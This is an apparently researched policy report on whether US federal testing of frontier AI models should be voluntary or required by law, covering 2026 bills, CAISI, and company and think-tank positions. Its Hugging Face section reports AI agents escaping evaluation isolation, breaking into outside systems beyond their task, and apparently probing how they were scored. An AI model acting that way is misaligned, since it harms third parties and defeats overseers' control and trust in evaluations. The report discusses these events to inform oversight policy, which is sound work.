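Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract, and they could use classified information that a private verifier might not be allowed to see. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. It moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect.

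It would be difficult to find enough evaluators. If CAISI placed five at each of the five companies with which it has announced testing agreements, those 25 people would cost $6.25 million a year, at the illustrative $250,000 per employee used earlier. That is more than half of CAISI's 2026 budget, and it doesn't include computing costs. IVOs could pay higher salaries and grow faster because developers would fund them, but they would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies they examine.

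#### Approval before release or power to intervene

Under the MONITOR Act's approval system, a developer would have to wait for an IVO to check a model before releasing it, even if the check took six weeks. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model on schedule while the IVO continued its assessment, and the government would have to act if it wanted the model withdrawn.

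A power to intervene works much better when a model stays on the developer's servers, as Fable 5 does, than when its weights are already public. A law could therefore sensibly require approval only for open-weight releases above some level of danger, though this rule might be the hardest to defend under the First Amendment.

#### Testing before internal use

The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally, which would help with models that companies keep for their own research. A check just before public release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents responsible were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Earlier testing would not completely solve the problem, since someone would still have to run the first test. Evaluators would also need rules for isolating the test environment.

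The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not require a test at this stage. But it would require large developers to cover decisions about internal use in their frameworks and to report catastrophic risks arising from that use.

#### State laws

Congress has been divided over what should happen to state laws for longer than over any detail of testing. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws." A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen took the opposite position in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

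California lawmakers introduced a new set of AI bills on the first day of their session in December, including some on self-improving AI and independent oversight of developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress sets only minimum requirements, a developer might have to satisfy federal and Californian evaluators with different standards. Companies therefore have a reason to support a federal law that overrides state laws, and Democrats could accept such an override in exchange for stricter testing.

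### Proposals in the Senate and the defence bill

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7. NIST would write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and developers could not release those models until an independent audit confirmed that they met the standards, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Testing would continue after that. Open-source models would have their own specialised standards, whereas the White House left open-weight models out of its testing framework.

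Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would divide the testing by subject. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said government experts would be best placed to test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. That division makes good use of existing expertise, and it would assign someone to test for deception and escape, which no federal agency clearly covers today. The framework has no legislative text, and the aide said the enforcement mechanism was undecided.

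Other senators were working on an AI bill without Cantwell. Majority Leader John Thune had said he was working on one, and in September *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Several narrower bills followed the summer's security incidents. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders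 went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

A testing measure could become law faster through the annual defence bill than through any of these bills. The testing requirement in the 2026 defence act covers only the Pentagon's own systems. For the 2027 bill, Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, on collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks". The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, so senators could take it up later, but it had not become part of the bill.

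### Status in December 2026 and the new Congress

| Proposal | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced in September 2025; not passed |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Discussion draft from June 2026; never introduced |
| H.R. 9363, to write CAISI into law (Obernolte) | Passed the House Science Committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Introduced on July 23; sent to two House committees |
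| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Published without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| Cantwell's framework | Principles published on October 7; no bill text |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Discussion draft published on December 2 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced on December 3 |

The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported that month in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

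Any bill that has not become law when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The MONITOR Act had only a month to pass when Schiff introduced it, so it is better understood as a proposal for 2027. The SAFE AI Act will not expire, because its sponsors have not formally introduced their draft.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again. Committee chairs decide which bills get hearings and votes, so proposals that set binding standards and don't override state laws have a better chance of reaching the floor than they did in 2026. Becoming law is much harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump, whose White House prefers agreements with companies to regulation, could veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.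 The sponsors still need Republican support, and one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act.

New committee chairs can affect testing without passing a law. They can hold hearings on the unpublished White House framework and subpoena test results that CAISI has not released.

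## Whether testing should be voluntary or required by law

Nearly everyone in this debate wants federal agencies to test frontier models. They disagree about whether developers should be free to refuse and what officials should be able to do when the results are bad. These questions are separate. Congress could require testing without letting anyone block a release, and in June 2026 the government forced a model off the market although no law required a test.

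### The case for voluntary testing

The Trump administration is the main defender of voluntary testing, with some support from free-market policy groups. On the day Trump signed EO 14409, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised him for rejecting mandatory licensing and keeping early contact with developers voluntary, according to the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

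One advantage of voluntary testing is speed. CAISI announced three new agreements four weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. Congress would have to pass the SAFE AI Act, and most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment.

Voluntary testing also gets evaluators help from the people who built the model. When CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent in 2025, its security specialists worked with OpenAI's engineers, which OpenAI called a new kind of collaboration. Engineers might be less open if the testers could fine their employer or block its product. The company's lawyers would want to check each answer, and CAISI might get only what the law entitled it to.

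Test methods are also immature, and evaluators can change a voluntary test as soon as they find a flaw. A benchmark named in a statute could remain the legal standard for years after models could solve all of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early risks entrenching bad policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm.

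Mandatory testing could also shrink the American lead over China. If a Chinese developer is six months behind, a six-week wait for approval would use up almost a quarter of that lead. The loss would be smaller if the rule covered only public releases, because the American developer could keep using the model to build its successor while it waited. The estimate is more realistic for a rule that also restricted internal use.

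### The case for a statute

A voluntary system depends on every developer agreeing to take part. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Meta and Nvidia still have no announced testing agreement with CAISI. A statute could cover them and any new company that reached the frontier, and penalise any that refused testing.

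A statute can also restrain the government. Congress could set a deadline for each decision, require officials to give reasons, and let developers appeal to a court. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for this purpose, though he also wants officials to have the power to block models.

The remaining arguments concern funding and publication. CAISI has a budget of about $11 million and no statute of its own. Congress could give it a permanent mandate and require it to publish at least the date, method and general result of each test, but it would still have to fund the center every year. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, asks how secret tests with secret results can reassure the public. In *Cato's Londoño* (2026), he also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for damage if the government had approved its model, which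 Congress could settle with a one-sentence provision.

### Whether agreements would survive a costly delay

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to delays that companies have accepted. OpenAI accepted a limited preview for GPT-5.6 and slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Stanton reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models.

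These examples don't show what would happen if a company had to hold back a finished model for months because of a federal finding while a competitor launched a similar one. Neither company was in that position. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under government pressure, and Anthropic chose the reason for its own delay and how long it would last. CAISI has not published a record of the tests it has asked for, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has already refused one.

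Voluntary testing could leave gaps even if each developer were very likely to cooperate. If each of five developers independently had a 95% chance of accepting a costly delay, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one refused.

A legal duty would not guarantee cooperation either, particularly if the penalty were small. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a full year of fines at that minimum would come to less than 2% of revenue, and the developer might decide that an early launch was worth the fine. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes penalties tied to global annual revenue that rise with repeated violations, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

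### Whether informal pressure is worse than a licence

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) opposes an "FDA for AI" but thinks the present arrangement could be worse than one. A regulator like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress can oversee it. In June, by contrast, he recounts, Anthropic had to negotiate privately over a restriction that nobody in the industry had expected.

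Dean Ball, an AI policy writer then at the Foundation for American Innovation who has since joined OpenAI, made a similar complaint. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called it understandable that officials were testing models before finishing the framework, but asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach".

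Informal expectations can also acquire legal weight. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a careful company. If a developer skipped the federal test and its model later caused harm, a victim could cite the skipped test as evidence of negligence.

Defenders of the present system can reply that its restrictions have been short. Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, whereas a licensing law would apply to every covered release while in force. Defenders can also cite the disclaimer in EO 14409, which Lawfare reads as a deliberate answer to the complaint about back-door licensing. However, the disclaimer did not stop the government from using export controls ten days later.

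The critics have the better argument, because a company can plan for a written rule and challenge it. But a new statute would solve the problem only if Congress also limited the older powers. Otherwise a developer could pass every test the statute required and still receive an export-control letter like Anthropic's. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londoño argues that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies, partly because that power threatens protected speech.

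### Whether tests are good enough for a legal threshold

Hacking ability is the best candidate for a legal threshold. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that it can be tested and is far less contested than whether a model could help build a bioweapon. The article supports the classified benchmark in Trump's order but says the order's main flaw is that the review is voluntary.

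Sceptics can point out that tests miss a lot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The British tests of Mythos Preview suggest that evaluations can still miss some of what a model can do.

Weak elicitation makes low scores unreliable but not high ones, so Congress could reasonably have a high score trigger a requirement, such as stronger safeguards or a further test. It would have much less reason to treat a low score as proof that a model was safe.

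Random variation would also produce some wrong decisions. Suppose the law covered any model that solved at least 60% of a set of 200 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 57% would reach the threshold by chance about one time in five. A developer could also keep asking for new tests until its model scored below 60%, unless the rules fixed the number of attempts in advance.

Congress could create the duty in a statute and let an agency choose the tasks and the threshold number after public comment, then revise them as tests improve. This would preserve much of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary testing want, but changes would take longer than they do now.

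### Capture and the advantage of large firms

Londoño expects any agency with power over releases to suffer regulatory capture, in which the companies it supervises gain control of it. He also expects officials to use reviews against companies they dislike. Stout sees similar dangers in the voluntary framework, which he thinks could become a gatekeeping system that favours established developers and gives future administrations too much leverage.

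Regulatory capture is a risk whether testing is voluntary or required by law. Three of the largest developers reviewed a draft of the unpublished federal framework. Large companies also try to shape legislation, but outsiders have a better chance of seeing and contesting it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected when Politico published the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that the company said it would revise the bill.

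Compliance costs could also favour large firms. If a yearly audit and its associated tests cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt smaller firms by covering only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. But under a size threshold, a small company could take someone else's powerful open-weight model, remove its safeguards and stay outside the law.

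The shortage of specialists makes capture harder to avoid. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that industry experts serve temporary "tours of duty" at CAISI. They would bring skills CAISI needs, but a tester who hoped to return to OpenAI might be reluctant to delay its next product. People move easily between these jobs. In the small group behind the Carnegie report, for example, one author now works at Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser, now works at OpenAI.

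### Open-weight and foreign models

Neither voluntary nor mandatory testing offers much control over a model whose weights a foreign developer has already published. But a statute could require testing of American open-weight models before their weights are published, a step the White House's voluntary framework does not include. Even supporters of light regulation have some reason to accept such a requirement, because developers cannot recall weights once they are public.

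Congress could require foreign companies to have their models tested before selling them in the United States. Ropes & Gray points out that, under the present framework, a foreign developer would submit its model to an American intelligence agency for classified evaluation, which could raise security concerns in its home country. A civilian tester such as CAISI might be more acceptable.

OpenAI proposes that federal agencies ban unevaluated frontier models from their own systems and stop buying products that rely on such models for sensitive work. The rule would give foreign and open-weight developers a commercial reason to seek a test, but it would not affect a criminal who had downloaded the weights.

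Amodei responds to the competition argument by saying that the United States can regulate its own developers and slow China's at the same time. He would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, block Chinese companies from using American data centres remotely, and protect model weights from theft. He also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If these measures worked, American developers could undergo longer tests without losing their lead. But Chinese open-weight models reached Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits within about half a year, so Congress can't assume that the lead will be long.

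### The Hugging Face break-in and the timing of tests

Most of this debate concerns tests before release, but the most serious publicly known incident of 2026 happened at an earlier stage. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

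Any test tied to release, voluntary or compulsory, would have come too late, so making the present system mandatory would not be enough. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had warned that evaluations triggered by deployment might not give the government enough visibility, and it proposed regular outside assessments that would cover internal use. But its proposed duty to report safety incidents applied to "deployed models" and, read literally, might not have covered the break-in a month later.

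Amodei's November proposal would apply earlier, requiring a developer to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or put one into internal use. Officials could block either step. Embedded evaluators would also have "roughly employee-like access" to the developer's safety practices.

Because the July incident began in a test, the more relevant safeguards are rules for the test itself that require isolated computers, close monitoring, and someone with authority to stop the run. An outside evaluator could check that these were in place before the company switched off a model's protections.

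Companies could agree to all of this without a statute. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the September accord covers training. OpenAI added monitoring and isolation after the break-in, and in September it pledged $1 billion to help protect critical services from cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). But these steps came after another company, Hugging Face, had been harmed. Hugging Face was not a party to any agreement about how OpenAI ran its tests, and this is a good argument for minimum rules that a developer can't waive.

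### Where the parties stand

The administration still prefers agreements. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). But his officials want developers to cooperate, and they have kept the powers they used in June.

OpenAI supports compulsory testing, but not a government veto. Under its June plan, Congress would first give CAISI a basis in statute, money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. By October, the company was also urging governments to enact safety and security requirements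 for developers.

Anthropic favors stronger government powers than OpenAI does, although its position has shifted. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including his company, had focused on modest measures such as transparency laws because few policymakers would consider anything stronger. That month Anthropic called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The draft bill that leaked in October set such a high bar for using that authority that Hashim judged the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In November, Amodei (2026) again took a stronger position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but said a complete pause in AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable.

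| Party | Should testing be compulsory? | Should officials be able to block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | No | EO 14409 disclaims a licence, but officials used export controls in June |
| OpenAI | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, by agencies or private testers they license | Yes, including during training and internal use |
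| Londoño, Cato Institute | Prefers industry-led development, but wants Congress to set the rules | Only for significant risks, with clear limits and oversight |

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI accept some outside checks, as their testing agreements and the September accord show, but it is less clear what law they want. Those documents do not show that the companies would accept the same checks as a legal duty.

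Londoño's criticism of the White House resembles that of people who want much stricter rules, but in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) he argued that a federal framework should override state laws. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September wants binding standards that states can exceed. Both want Congress to act, but they would probably oppose each other's bills.

### Middle positions

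Congress could establish and fund CAISI by statute while leaving participation voluntary. Obernolte's H.R. 9363 and Young's S. 3952 would do roughly this. CAISI would no longer depend on the Commerce Secretary for its existence, and Congress could add a duty to publish results. A developer could still refuse a test, but CAISI would be more likely to be ready if Congress later made testing mandatory.

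Trump is also least likely to veto this kind of bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londoño argues that the threat of a veto creates an opening for light-touch legislation. Obernolte's bill passed its committee unanimously, so a modest version already has support from both parties.

OpenAI's phased plan goes further, but it would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the statutory deadline because it lacked staff or computers. This clause protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that a future Congress or president could make the test optional again by underfunding CAISI. A short automatic extension of the deadline when early results looked dangerous would reduce that risk.

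Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models. Government-certified auditors would check each developer against its own published safety framework, according to a summary by the AI education company SmarterX. An auditor of the whole company could examine how it runs internal tests, so this approach suits the Hugging Face problem better than a check before release. Companies would still write their own standards, a weakness the accord shares.

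Under California's SB 53, developers similarly design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can verify their claims. Singer and colleagues see the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later rules, including federal ones. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so Congress may soon be able to compare what companies report when the law requires it with what they volunteer elsewhere.

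### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are largely about facts that the government could collect. CAISI could record how often developers refuse a test, how long each test delays a launch, and how often a model later shows a dangerous ability that the test missed. It could also ask engineers, in confidence, whether they would share less if testing were compulsory. A few years of records would show whether developers keep voluntary agreements and whether a threshold could work. How testing affects competition with China is also partly a factual question, but it is harder to answer because nobody can observe how quickly American developers would have moved without the tests.

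Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Amodei worries most about a company that ignores a danger, and Londoño about an official who abuses the power to stop it. Both could happen, and a law that reduces one risk may increase the other. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that democratic governments should set the limits on AI development, whereas the White House says release decisions belong to the companies.

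People also differ over how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Suppose that a compulsory six-week test would catch one dangerous model in every 50 releases. The other 49 would each be released six weeks late, a combined delay of 294 weeks, and hospitals, researchers and software defenders would wait longer for better tools. Some people would accept that delay to stop the dangerous model, while others would rather release all 50 on time and spend money on defence instead.
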